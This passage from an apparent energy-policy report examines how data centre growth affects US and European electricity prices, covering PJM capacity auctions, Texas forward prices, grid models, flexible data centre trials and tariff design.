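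The mid-Atlantic states may already differ from the rest of the country. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review that Energy Central says the industry's Data Center Coalition funded, notes that Berkeley Lab's results for the PJM region differed from those elsewhere. Wiser and colleagues point out that PJM's capacity auctions began to raise retail prices there in 2025, the year after their data end.

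## Market prices: capacity auctions and forward contracts

PJM's capacity auctions offer more direct evidence about data centres than comparisons between states. The rules that turn a demand forecast into a price are public, so PJM's independent market monitor can rerun an auction with data centres removed from the forecast. The monitor uses this method to attribute 46% of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Texas has no capacity market, but traders there buy and sell contracts for electricity to be delivered years later. The prices of those contracts in March 2026 gave no sign that traders expected a lasting increase in prices.

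### How a forecast becomes a price

PJM holds a main auction for each delivery year, which runs from 1 June to 31 May, and smaller ones later to adjust for changes. The main auction is meant to take place three years before the delivery year starts, but delays have cut this to about two. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues at New Jersey's utility regulator describe how PJM determines the price.

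PJM starts by forecasting peak demand in each zone from weather records, past load, economic growth and trends in appliance use. It then asks utilities about large new customers and adjusts the total. Most of the expected data centre load enters the forecast through these adjustments.

Plants break down and forecasts are sometimes wrong, so PJM needs more capacity than the forecast peak. It simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and plant failures to find the reserve that would limit shortages to one day in ten years on average. It also gives each type of plant a credit based on how much it helps in a shortage. An eight-hour battery had a credit of 70% for 2027/28, so 100 MW of these batteries counted as 70 MW.

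PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the figures for the newest auction, whose results were published in July 2026. Its figures imply a forecast peak of about 166 GW. Adding the 20% reserve gives 199 GW of installed capacity. At an average credit of about 78%, the requirement is 156 GW of accredited capacity.

PJM then draws a demand curve around the requirement. In the current design, the price is at its maximum if supply is 99% of the requirement or less, half the maximum at 101.5%, and zero at 106%. The maximum depends on the cost of building a new gas plant. Owners of nearly all existing plants must offer their capacity in the auction. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets the curve, and every accepted plant receives the same price unless transmission limits split the region.

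The curve is steep, so a small change in the forecast can be very expensive. Another 1 GW of forecast peak demand adds about 0.94 GW to the requirement. On the steepest part of the curve, with the same plants on offer, this raises the price by about 12% of the maximum. The maximum for 2028/29 would have been about $555 per megawatt per day without a price cap. PJM pays the higher price to every plant, so if supply had been close to the requirement, one extra gigawatt in the forecast would have cost about $3.4 billion for the year.

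Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in December 2024 that the maximum price in PJM's capacity auctions was unreasonable. The settlement kept the price between roughly $175 and $325 per megawatt per day for two delivery years, and in April 2026 FERC extended the limits for two more.

### Prices by delivery year

The table gives the clearing price for most of the region, PJM's estimate of that price without the cap and floor, and the clearing price multiplied by the capacity bought.

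| Delivery year | Clearing price ($/MW-day) | Simulated price without limits ($/MW-day) | Price times capacity ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 164.77 | – | 10.9 |
| 2019/20 | 100.00 | – | 7.0 |
| 2020/21 | 76.53 | – | 7.0 |
| 2021/22 | 140.00 | – | 9.3 |
| 2022/23 | 50.00 | – | 3.9 |
| 2023/24 | 34.13 | – | 2.2 |
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | – | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | – | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 388.57 | 16.1 |
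| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 529.80 | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 554.72 | 16.4 |

The last three prices are all at the cap, which varies slightly from year to year. They no longer show how scarce capacity is. Once the price is at the cap, more data centres increase the shortfall rather than the price. According to PJM (2025), the 2027/28 auction was the first in which the whole region fell short of the requirement. It fell short by 6.5 GW, and the 2028/29 auction fell short by 6.8 GW.

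High prices have so far attracted little new supply. PJM bought 138 GW in the July 2026 auction, but only 525 MW came from new plants and expansions of existing ones. In PJM's simulation of the auction without the price limits, the total cost was $13.3 billion higher, but PJM bought only 77 MW more capacity. The simulation used the offers that owners actually made, and some owners might have offered more plants if they had expected a higher price.

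### From the auction to the bill

Suppliers pay for capacity according to their customers' share of peak demand, and recover the cost through their rates. Capacity costs rose when the 2025/26 delivery year began in June 2025. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's markets, implies an average capacity cost of about $4/MWh from January to May and $19/MWh from June to December. Capacity's share of the total wholesale cost rose from 5.4% to 22.2%.

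For a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month, the increase is about $15 a month if its demand follows the regional pattern, and more if it uses a lot at peak times. When it pays the increase depends on its supplier's contracts. In New Jersey, where suppliers buy almost all their capacity through the auctions, average bills rose by 17–20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues name capacity prices as one of the reasons.

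Other customers are better protected. PJM points out that the total customers pay differs from the $16.4 billion in the table, because some utilities supply themselves from their own plants and some buyers have contracts at other prices. A utility that owns plants pays the auction price for its customers but also receives it for its generators. Whether customers get the benefit depends on state regulation.

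Energy contributed more than capacity to the rise in PJM's wholesale electricity costs in 2025. The total cost rose by $27/MWh, from $56 to $83, with energy accounting for almost $17 of the increase and capacity for about $9.50. According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), fuel and other consumables made up 58.5% of the increase in the energy price. A PJM customer's higher bill is therefore probably not due entirely to the capacity auctions, let alone to data centres.

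### The auctions without data centres

The monitor estimates the effect of data centres by rerunning the auction with the plant owners' actual offers, but with existing and expected data centre load removed from the demand forecast. The table shows the difference in cost. The last row is an estimate that the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, gave Utility Dive after the July 2026 auction.

| Delivery year | Cost attributed to data centres | Share of the auction's cost |
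|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $29.4 billion | 46% |

Most of this money went to plants that already existed. Lahvis and colleagues note that including data centres raised the cost of the 2026/27 auction by 82% but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%. The monitor calls the result a massive wealth transfer from customers to the owners of power plants.

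The cap holds down the cost of the real auction, while the floor can hold up the cost of the one without data centres, which narrows the gap between them. The falling share in the table therefore does not mean that data centres matter less than they did. Without these limits, data centres would have raised the cost by 278% in 2026/27 and 283% in 2027/28, which implies about $14 billion and $19 billion, two to three times the amounts in the table.

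Much of the cost comes from data centres that did not exist when PJM held the auction. The forecast for 2027/28 included 17.1 GW of data centre load, of which 13.0 GW was new. Utility Dive reported in January 2026 that the monitor attributed about $6.2 billion of that auction's $6.5 billion to data centres not yet built.

That would leave $0.3 billion for existing data centres, but the split depends on the order in which the monitor removes the two groups. Removing only the 4.1 GW of existing load would have reduced the requirement by about 3.8 GW. PJM would still have been 2.8 GW short, so the price would have stayed at the cap and existing data centres would appear to have cost nothing. The combined estimate for all data centres is therefore more meaningful than either part.

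Even the combined estimate is slightly artificial, because it removes the data centres and keeps everything else the same. If prices had stayed low for several years, some owners would probably have closed old plants, making capacity scarcer and more expensive. The monitor accepts that supply would eventually have tightened without data centres, but argues, in remarks quoted by RTO Insider, that this would have happened slowly enough for the market to respond. The re-run is therefore better evidence about one auction than about what customers would have paid over a decade.

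### Other causes of the price increase

The IEA lists several other reasons for PJM's high prices. New plants wait years for a grid connection. PJM lowered the capacity credits of some gas plants. The monitor also found that PJM introduced its new auction design before testing it fully, and that the results were too sensitive to modelling assumptions.

By the monitor's own figures, causes other than data centres more than doubled the cost of the capacity auction. Without any data centres, the 2025/26 auction would have cost about $5.4 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for the actual auction a year earlier. These other causes contributed somewhat more than this comparison suggests, because the $2.2 billion already includes the effect of data centres operating at the time.

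Lower credits for gas plants are one possible explanation. Many gas plants failed during a winter storm in December 2022, and PJM changed how it calculates credits partly in response. Lower credits reduce the capacity that owners can sell. But PJM also uses the average credit to calculate the capacity requirement, so the requirement falls too, which offsets part of the effect.

A higher reserve target has no such offset. PJM raised it from 17.8% for 2025/26 to 20% for 2027/28, which added about 2.8 GW to the accredited capacity it needed, while data centres added nearly 16 GW. The 2027/28 auction would still have been 3.7 GW short with the old target, but there would have been no shortage without data centres.

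The connection queue explains why supply failed to respond to the new demand. Lahvis and colleagues cite an average of 7.4 years for gas projects to go from application to connection agreement. If PJM had processed applications faster, more plants might have been available and the same data centres would have raised prices less. The shortage required both rapid growth in demand and slow growth in supply. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* likewise attributes it to a surge in data centre load together with problems in global supply chains.

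In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put far more of the blame on PJM. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the AI and energy industries, rebuilt the model PJM uses to set its reserve. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This does not contradict the monitor's $23.1 billion for the auctions covering 2025/26 to 2027/28. On a steep demand curve, correcting the model or removing the data centres could each have lowered the price a great deal, and the savings would overlap.

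These objections weaken the monitor's attribution but do not refute it. Data centres added enough demand to turn a comfortable supply into a shortage, and no other change in demand was nearly as large. They account for about 30 of the 32 GW of peak growth that PJM expects between 2024 and 2030. But the dollar figures measure only how much less the auctions would have cost without data centres under PJM's actual rules. The same demand could have cost much less under better rules or with a faster interconnection queue, so the figures do not show how much of the increase should be blamed on data centres.

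### Paying for data centres that may never open

Most of the attributed cost comes from expected load, so it depends heavily on the load forecast, which the IEA warns may include duplicate or speculative connection requests. PJM's latest forecast for 2026 was lower than its forecast from a year earlier, even though its long-term projections rose.

Forecasts of large loads have so far erred in both directions. Lahvis and colleagues report that large loads in summer 2025 were 14% above forecast in northern Illinois and 12% above forecast in Dominion's zone, which includes most of Virginia's data centres. In three other zones, none of the additions that utilities had forecast appeared. Speculative requests are therefore a problem, but PJM does not always overestimate demand.

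Forecasting too much demand is expensive because customers pay for capacity to meet the forecast even if the demand does not appear. PJM lowered its demand forecast for 2027/28 after holding the auction for that year, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*. Later auctions can adjust the amount of capacity for a delivery year, but they do not change the price set in the main auction. The market monitor describes the effect of data centres on prices up to May 2028 as irreversible.

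PJM has tightened its forecasting rules. A new load of at least 50 MW now counts as firm only if it is backed by a financial commitment and by an electricity service obligation, a construction commitment or a long-term supply commitment. PJM may leave other projects out of the forecast it uses for auctions. It also hired Charles River Associates, a consultancy, to produce an independent forecast. The consultancy's *Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology* (2026) combines information on individual projects with an analysis of the whole market, which should help to expose duplicates when developers' plans add up to more than the industry can build.

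### Attempts to change the auctions since April 2026

PJM's board proposed larger changes on 27 July 2026. It proposed a one-off purchase of 6.8 GW, the shortfall in the latest auction, at prices fixed for 15 years to give investors in new plants more certainty. From June 2027, new large loads that had not arranged their own new supply would have to cut their use before other customers in a shortage. From the 2029/30 auction, PJM would leave out of the forecast any new large load that it had not already counted for 2028/29, until enough new supply was available.

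Who would pay for the extra purchase soon became a problem. PJM told FERC that the purchase's success depended on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about cost allocation. PJM had planned to start taking offers on 30 September but postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

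The monitor would go further than PJM's board. It wants PJM to hold its normal auctions without data centre load and run a separate one in which data centres buy capacity from new plants. Each data centre would sign a contract with a generator and carry the risk itself. Those that brought no new supply would wait for a connection or agree that PJM could cut them off before other customers. Other customers would then not have to pay for forecasts of data centre demand that proved too high.

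In November, Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, asked FERC for a different remedy. *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (Howland, 2026) reported that the company wants a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year. PJM would know by then which data centres were close to opening. But a high price would come too late for anyone to build a plant in response, so investors would have to rely more on their own expectations.

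None of these proposals has settled what happens to the next auction, for 2029/30. PJM plans to hold it from 9 to 15 December 2026, with a cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91 (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). In November, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to wait until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Advocates from Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois took the request to FERC on 27 November. PJM wants to go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*). The cap limits the damage from a poor forecast, but a price at the cap would still be more than eleven times the price for 2024/25.

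### Forward prices in Texas

A forward price is the price a buyer and seller agree on today for electricity delivered later. Suppose a Texas supplier agrees to pay $70/MWh for power in July 2029. If the market price that month turns out to be $120, the supplier saves $50 on each megawatt-hour. If it is $40, the supplier pays $30 more than the market price. Both sides have money at stake, so the forward price reflects what they know about future demand, fuel costs and new power plants.

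The IEA looked at forward prices for on-peak hours, roughly weekday days and evenings, at ERCOT's North Hub, a trading point for northern Texas. As of 5 March 2026, these prices varied a lot by season but were otherwise fairly flat through to 2030. Texas is one of the busiest places in the world for data centre construction, so this is some evidence that data centres don't inevitably make electricity more expensive.

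The IEA interprets the flat forward curve as a sign that traders expected supply to keep up with demand, not as proof that data centres have no effect on prices. Developers in Texas are quickly adding solar, wind and batteries. Traders may also doubt that many of the announced data centres will open, since the queue for connections overstates future demand. Or they may expect state rules such as those in Senate Bill 6 to slow new connections. Gas plants often set the market price, so expectations about gas could outweigh the effect of data centres.

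The curve is also a poor measure of the effect of data centres because it shows how prices change from year to year, but not what they would be without data centres. If cheap solar power and batteries would otherwise have lowered prices, data centres could have raised them substantially and the curve would still be flat. Data centres might also have raised prices for every year by a similar amount, which would leave the curve just as flat.

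Forward prices can also differ from what traders expect the market price to be. A supplier that fears a price spike may pay more than the price it expects, as a homeowner pays for insurance, and a developer who needs a guaranteed income to get a loan may accept less. Few people trade contracts for delivery several years ahead, so the price for 2030 may reflect only a small number of deals. The curve also dates from March 2026, and changes in gas prices or construction plans could have moved it by December.

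The EIA's modelled 79% increase in the Texas wholesale price is compatible with this curve, because the EIA assumed faster demand growth and no extra plants. Traders in March apparently thought this combination unlikely, though they could be wrong.

### Why the two markets differ

Supply explains part of the difference. Texas has added solar plants and batteries quickly, while PJM's high capacity prices have attracted few new plants. This could change, since developers applied to connect about 220 GW of generation in the first round of PJM's reformed queue. Many of these projects may never open, but even a small share would more than fill the present shortfall.

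Demand forecasts also affect prices differently in the two markets. PJM makes one official forecast, buys capacity to match it, and charges customers across the region for that capacity. If a utility reports a data centre that never opens, other customers pay for the capacity bought to serve it. In Texas, each trader decides which announcements to believe and loses money by believing too many. Speculative projects should therefore have less influence on forward prices in Texas than on PJM's auctions.

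The two prices are also not directly comparable, because PJM's capacity price comes on top of what generators earn from selling electricity, whereas ERCOT's electricity price has to cover the cost of plants as well. Customers in Texas pay less in advance for data centres that may never open, but have less protection if data centres open before enough power plants do.

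## Models of future bills and trials of flexible data centres

Growth in data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise average US wholesale prices by 6–29% by 2030, and by up to 57% in the worst-affected region, according to a recent model of the power system. Researchers can use a model, but not a forward price, to compare the same year with and without data centres.

Modellers usually assume that data centres draw the same power whatever the state of the grid. If operators could cut their power use for a few dozen hours a year, the grid would need fewer new power plants. Engineers have shown that this is technically possible, but the published trials involved clusters drawing around 100 kilowatts (kW), about a thousandth of the power used by a large data centre.

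### How the models work

A capacity-expansion model is a computer program that finds the cheapest way to meet a forecast of demand. The modeller enters the existing plants and lines, the cost of building and running new ones, and the demand in each region for a sample of hours. The program then minimises

Σ (c × K) + Σ (h × o × p)

where K is the new capacity of each type, c is its annual cost per megawatt, p is a plant's output in a sample hour, o is its running cost per MWh, and h is the number of real hours that the sample hour represents. Supply must equal demand in every region and hour, and no plant or line can exceed its limit.

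The modeller runs the program with and without data centre growth and compares the results. As in a real wholesale market, the most expensive plant in use sets the price in most hours. In the few hours when supply is tight, the price also includes the cost of building more capacity. Once prices are high enough to pay for new plants, further demand mostly leads to more plants rather than higher prices. These models therefore tend to show smaller price increases than the EIA's short-run study, which added no plants.

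Most of these programs also treat future demand as known, so they don't include plants left idle by bad forecasts or shortages caused by data centres opening unexpectedly. PJM's auctions show that real planners do worse. The results are therefore closer to the cost of growth under good planning than to a forecast of actual bills.

### Projections for the United States

*Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers* (Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues, 2025) gave the first results on this question from the Open Energy Outlook, a modelling project run by Carnegie Mellon University and North Carolina State University. It assumed that demand would initially grow by 23% a year for data centres and 30% for cryptocurrency mining, then slow as it approached a ceiling. In the model, this growth raised wholesale prices by 2030 by 8% nationally and by more than 25% in central and northern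 Virginia, where data centres needed another 100 TWh a year. More than 25 GW of old coal plants that would otherwise have closed stayed open, because running them was cheaper in the short run than building new gas or nuclear plants.

NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) describes the same team's newer estimate, which produced the 6–29% range. The model divides the 48 contiguous states into 26 regions. Despite the title, the percentages refer to wholesale prices, not bills. The national range would add about $2.40 to $11.60 to the earlier hypothetical $100 bill, of which $40 is for generation, and a 57% increase would add almost $23.

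Federal subsidies probably explain some of the difference between the two results. Wade and colleagues included the clean energy incentives of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, while the newer study treats their return as a possible policy and finds that it would reduce the cost of data centre growth. Gas prices also have a large effect. Spreading data centres more widely would reduce the price increase in places like Virginia but would barely change the national average.

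*Rapid Data Center Growth Risk Utility Bill & Emissions Increases* (2025), by the environmental campaign group Sierra Club, models PJM alone. It estimates the extra cost of data centres at $160 billion through 2040, or about 10% for the average household customer.

### From power plants to household bills in Texas

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) also estimated what households would pay for new transmission lines. They placed 371 announced Texas projects, totalling 38.9 GW of capacity by 2030, on a simplified map of the state's grid and assumed each would run at 90% of capacity. They then simulated May to October using demand and weather from each year from 2019 to 2023.

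With 2023 weather, data centres raise household costs by 1.64 cents/kWh, or about $16 for 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of this and new transmission for the rest. The average wholesale price rises by 43%, from $26 to $38/MWh. In the EIA's model, the increase in Texas was 79% from far less extra demand, which suggests that prices rise much less when companies have time to build.

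Costs also depend on where companies can build. If new gas plants can go only where gas plants already exist, and nobody builds new transmission lines, serving the data centres requires $16.7 billion of investment a year, including for 78 GW of batteries. Adding transmission cuts this to $4.5 billion. If companies can also build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase in household electricity prices falls from 1.64 to 0.92 cents/kWh.

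The 1.64-cent estimate depends heavily on how Zhou and colleagues treat rare price spikes. They cap modelled prices at $5,000/MWh, the highest offer ERCOT allows, but new plants in the model recover much of their cost in the few hours when prices exceed that level. Without the cap, wholesale prices would rise by $24–27/MWh instead of about $11/MWh.

ERCOT raises prices as its reserves shrink. When Zhou and colleagues included this rule, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.81 cents/kWh with 2023 weather but 2.34–2.89 cents with weather from the other four years. Adding about half a cent for transmission brings the total to roughly 1.3 cents with 2023 weather and 3 cents with weather from the other years. The main estimate may therefore be too low for most years.

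Other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Many of the 371 projects may never open. The comparison case also uses demand from 2019–2023, with no growth in demand from homes or factories. If other customers would have needed new power plants anyway, prices would have risen towards the cost of those plants even without data centres.

With fewer data centres, however, the price increase would shrink less than proportionally. Wholesale prices still rise by 0.67 cents/kWh with only a quarter of the announced load, compared with 1.12 cents with all of it. This is because any growth that requires new plants has to bring prices close to the level that covers the cost of those plants.

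### Europe to 2050

*Powering the Future of AI* covers 33 European countries. In a moderate scenario with about 280 TWh of AI demand in 2050, the average cost of electricity rises from €106 to €120/MWh in Germany and from €125 to €160/MWh in the United Kingdom.

The British figure is hard to believe. If AI added 20% to the country's demand, each additional MWh would have to cost about €335 to raise the average by €35. A smaller addition would have to cost more per MWh. The paper also gives the same range, 73–723, once as TWh of extra demand and once as GW of extra capacity. Its cost estimates indicate, at best, the direction of change.

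The modelled average cost in 2050 is €2–4/MWh higher if AI demand collapses after 2035 than if it keeps growing. By the time demand falls, companies have already built gas plants and other long-lived capacity to meet it, and Europe keeps using them instead of adding cheaper renewables.

### Why the projections differ

The table compares the main results.

| Area and period | What rises | Increase due to data centres |
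|---|---|---|
| United States in 2030, 2025 model | Wholesale price | 8%; over 25% in central and northern Virginia |
| United States in 2030, 2026 model | Wholesale price | 6–29%; up to 57% in one region |
| Texas in 2030, May–October | Household cost | 1.64 cents/kWh, or 0.92 with gas plants nearby |
| PJM through 2040 | Average household rate | About 10% |
| Germany in 2050 | Average cost of electricity | 13% |
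| United Kingdom in 2050 | Average cost of electricity | 28% |

Some of the variation comes from measuring different things, since wholesale prices can rise much faster than average costs. The US figures also include cryptocurrency mining.

Assumptions about demand differ too. The research firm Rhodium Group projects that US data centres will use the equivalent of 10% of the country's power generation in 2030 in its baseline, and 14% if their annual growth rate is 30% higher. But the Texas results suggest that the cost of new plants and the freedom to build them in the right place can matter as much as the amount of demand.

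In some places bills could even fall. T&D World's *Load growth is only one piece of the electricity price puzzle* reports an estimate that each extra gigawatt of data centres on the Californian utility PG&E's system could lower average household bills by 1–2% if data centres pay the full cost of connecting. This is consistent with EPRI's argument that load growth is more likely to lower prices on expensive systems.

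### Why a few hours a year matter

The IEA finds that existing electricity systems have room for all the data centre capacity it expects through 2035 if the new sites can reduce demand in 0.1–1% of hours, or about 9 to 88 hours a year.

Cutting use for so few hours is enough because grids are built for a peak that rarely occurs. The hypothetical utility from earlier has a peak of 10 GW. Suppose demand exceeds 9 GW for only 88 hours a year. A new 1 GW data centre that switches off in those hours never pushes the peak above 10 GW, so the utility needs no new capacity for it. The data centre gives up about 1% of its annual electricity use, and the fixed cost per unit falls from $49.5 to about $43.4/MWh, almost as low as if the grid had plenty of spare capacity. In many of those hours, it would have to cut only part of its load.

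Norris and colleagues at Duke University reached a similar conclusion for the United States in 2025. As Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shift or curtail?*, the Duke team added a constant load to past demand in 22 large grid areas and cut that load whenever total demand would have exceeded the historical seasonal peak. The areas could take 76 GW of new load if its annual energy use were cut by 0.25%, and 126 GW if it were cut by 1%.

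The Duke percentages are shares of energy, not hours, so operators would have to cut load more often than readers might assume. A data centre that cuts its load by a quarter for 200 hours gives up about 0.6% of its annual energy, but must do so in 2.3% of the hours in a year.

Regional shares of the national total also differ widely. PJM could take only about 18 GW at a 0.5% cut, while it expects data centre demand to grow by about 30 GW between 2024 and 2030. The Duke calculation also assumes that the plants that met past peaks stay open.

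### What spare room leaves out

Neither estimate shows whether local lines can deliver the power. Zhou and colleagues modelled this by adding a 5 GW load at six places in Texas without any new plants or lines. In and around Houston, Austin, Tolar and southern Dallas–Fort Worth, the load caused a shortage of 25–140 GWh between May and October. If the load ran at 90% of capacity, that would be 0.1–0.7% of its use in those months, close to the IEA's range.

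The shortage was about 28% of the load's electricity use at Abilene and about 95% at Childress, in the north-west. A data centre at Childress could hardly run without new infrastructure, however flexible its operator was.

Flexibility at peak times also has little effect on the cost of electricity in the other 99% of hours. Power plants still have to supply the data centre in those hours, and some may be expensive to run. A flexible data centre can therefore avoid the cost of new capacity and still raise the wholesale price.

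Khanal and colleagues included both effects in a capacity-expansion model of PJM. They assumed that 30% of data centre load had to run at all times. Operators could move another 50% to a later hour or another site. They could also interrupt the remaining 20%, but could cut no more than 5% of the energy it would use in a year. In the model, this flexibility reduced PJM's total cost by 0.8% in 2028 and by 6.0%, or $3.6 billion a year, in 2038, compared with fully inflexible data centres.

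By 2038 the flexible data centres avoid the need for 44 GW of new gas plants, which accounts for about two-thirds of the saving. But operating costs rise by $2.8 billion because old coal plants run more in place of the unbuilt gas plants. PJM's carbon emissions rise by a third. If all customers shared the net saving equally, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would save about $2 a month.

The saving depends on shortages being brief. The ten tightest hours in the model all fall on three summer evenings, so operators can postpone work until the next morning or midday. When Khanal and colleagues required data centres to help for the equivalent of about 2,500 hours a year, the saving in 2038 fell to 2.5%.

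The small saving in 2028 may be an underestimate. In the model, an extra megawatt of capacity that year is worth about $13,000, or $36 per day, but PJM's auction for 2028/29 ended at the cap of $325 per megawatt per day. The model assumes that developers can quickly build 19 GW of solar and some new gas plants, which they have so far failed to do.

### How data centres can be flexible

On-site batteries or gas turbines can replace grid electricity at peak times while the servers keep running. Operators can also briefly reduce the power they use for cooling. They can also slow chips, postpone computing jobs or move them to another data centre.

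Batteries are the least disruptive choice for computing customers, but how much they help the grid depends on how long they can supply power. Traditional backup batteries run for only a few minutes, until generators start. They can cover a sudden fault but not a shortage lasting hours, and six of the ten tightest hours in Khanal and colleagues' model occur on one August evening. Even for a four-hour battery, PJM projects a credit of only 22% of its capacity in 2038.

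Moving computing work needs no new equipment, but the IEA describes several obstacles. A company that rents out space in a data centre may not know what its tenants' servers are doing, so it cannot tell which jobs could wait. Contracts may also require an operator to pay customers a penalty if it interrupts their service.

The financial obstacle is probably the hardest to remove. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre, and most of the money goes into computing equipment that earns nothing while idle. In Khanal and colleagues' model, flexibility saves PJM $5.4 per MWh of data centre demand in 2038. Even if all of that saving went to the operator, a site with a constant load of 100 MW would receive less than $5 million a year, while its equipment can cost billions. The IEA therefore expects the promise of an earlier grid connection to persuade more operators than payments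 for cutting demand.

### Field trials

Emerald AI, a start-up, sells software that adjusts computing work in response to signals from the grid. It carried out its first field trial in May 2025 at a commercial data centre owned by Oracle in Phoenix, Arizona. According to *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025), the team labelled each computing job by how much it could slow down: not at all, or by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over several hours. The software then limited the chips' power, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips.

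On two days of high demand, the local utilities asked for a 25% cut lasting three hours, phased in and out gradually. The cluster of 256 chips made the cut both times and kept every job within its limit. The team ran 33 experiments in total, with the same success. In one of the job mixes, the software had to leave 14 of the cluster's 32 machines at full speed.

Emerald AI has since tested its software under harder conditions. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo et al., 2026) describes a five-day trial in London in which EPRI and the grid company National Grid sent 22 requests, some without warning. The software did not know when jobs would start or finish. In a separate trial, the team limited the power of a cluster in Ashburn, Virginia, and let software redirect computing requests to Chicago.

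| Trial | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 256 chips, about 100 kW | 25% less power for three hours |
| London | 96 chips, 130 kW | 30% less within 40 seconds; cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours |
| Virginia to Chicago | Two clusters of 80 chips, 60 kW each | About 10% of requests moved during a three-hour limit |

The London result is the most impressive, because a 40-second response is fast enough to help when a power plant suddenly fails. But the jobs there were training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and processing requests in batches, with no users waiting for answers. The Virginia trial included simulated users waiting for answers, and the average wait for the first part of an answer rose by only about 30 milliseconds in Ashburn.

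Moving work from Virginia to Chicago, which raised Chicago's power use by 3.1 kW in this trial, can relieve crowded lines in Virginia. But both places are in PJM, so the move does much less for a shortage of power plants across the whole region. The trial could not reveal this drawback.

Most of the people who wrote up these trials work for Emerald AI. Others work for the chip designer NVIDIA and for Oracle, which also have an interest in faster grid connections. The measurements are detailed and the utilities set demanding targets, so there is little reason to doubt that the software works. It is less certain that paying customers would accept slower jobs, because the teams chose the jobs and decided how far each could slow down. A full-size site also has to coordinate its cooling and electrical equipment with thousands of chips.

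In October 2025, NVIDIA, Emerald AI and their partners announced a 96 MW flexible data centre in Manassas, Virginia, more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. It was due to open in the first half of 2026 (S&P Global, 2025). A later company statement, published in Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*, reports further tests in Oregon, including a response to a 24-hour emergency, but still presents the Virginia site as a future test.

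AI developers have begun to make promises too. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it would reduce electricity use during grid emergencies at the US campuses it develops directly, according to *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026). *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the company is testing the programme in Georgia.

### Non-firm connections

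A data centre's voluntary promise to cut its demand saves other customers little money if planners still build for its full load. Under a non-firm connection, a customer must agree to cut its demand when the grid is short of capacity. The customer may get power years earlier, and planners can leave the interruptible part of its load out of the peak they build for.

Data centres and utilities both need to know how often the cuts can happen, how long they can last and how much warning the operator will get. In June 2026, they were still looking for common rules, according to Trabish's *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (2026). EPRI has developed a classification of flexible loads that could help, and its staff used it to design the London tests. National Grid plans to use the London data to help shape British rules on faster connections for flexible sites (*UK-first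 trial of AI Grid Technology*).

Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, which requires large new loads to install equipment for remote disconnection and to cut their use in grid emergencies. The federal regulator, FERC, ordered six grid operators in June 2026 to justify or reform their rules for large loads and to develop services for flexible ones. But Khanal and colleagues report that in October FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut off new large loads that lack their own supply before cutting off other customers. PJM therefore still lacks the rule that would have made it easiest to exclude these loads from its capacity requirement.

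Flexible data centres can also shift costs to others. In Texas, customers pay for transmission according to their demand at four summer peaks. A data centre that cuts its use at those times pays less towards the lines, even if it needs them for the rest of the year. Zhou and colleagues estimate that if data centres paid nothing under this formula, household costs would rise by 1.87 cents/kWh instead of 1.64.

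## Who pays: tariffs, contracts and pledges

A data centre can lower the average price of electricity and still raise household bills, because regulators decide how utilities divide their costs among customers. By April 2026, utilities or regulators in 24 US states had approved or proposed special terms for very large customers, according to the IEA. Seven technology companies had also promised the White House that households would not pay for the companies' data centres. The IEA expects the new terms to reduce utilities' risks, but is less sure that they will protect consumers.

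### How a utility recovers the cost of its grid

Most grid charges are based on either energy or power. With an energy charge, a customer pays for each kilowatt-hour it uses. With a power charge, it pays for each kilowatt of its highest load, its load when the whole system peaks, or the capacity it has reserved. New customers usually also pay a one-off connection charge.

A steady load pays much more if grid charges are based on energy use rather than peak load. A data centre with a peak of 1 MW and a load factor of 85% uses 7,446 MWh a year, while a group of households with the same combined peak and a load factor of 40% uses 3,504 MWh. At $10/MWh, the data centre pays about $74,000 a year in grid charges and the households pay $35,000. If the network company collects the same total through a charge on peak load, each pays about $55,000. Companies build grids for the peak, so a peak charge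 often reflects costs better, but it would raise these households' grid charges by more than half.

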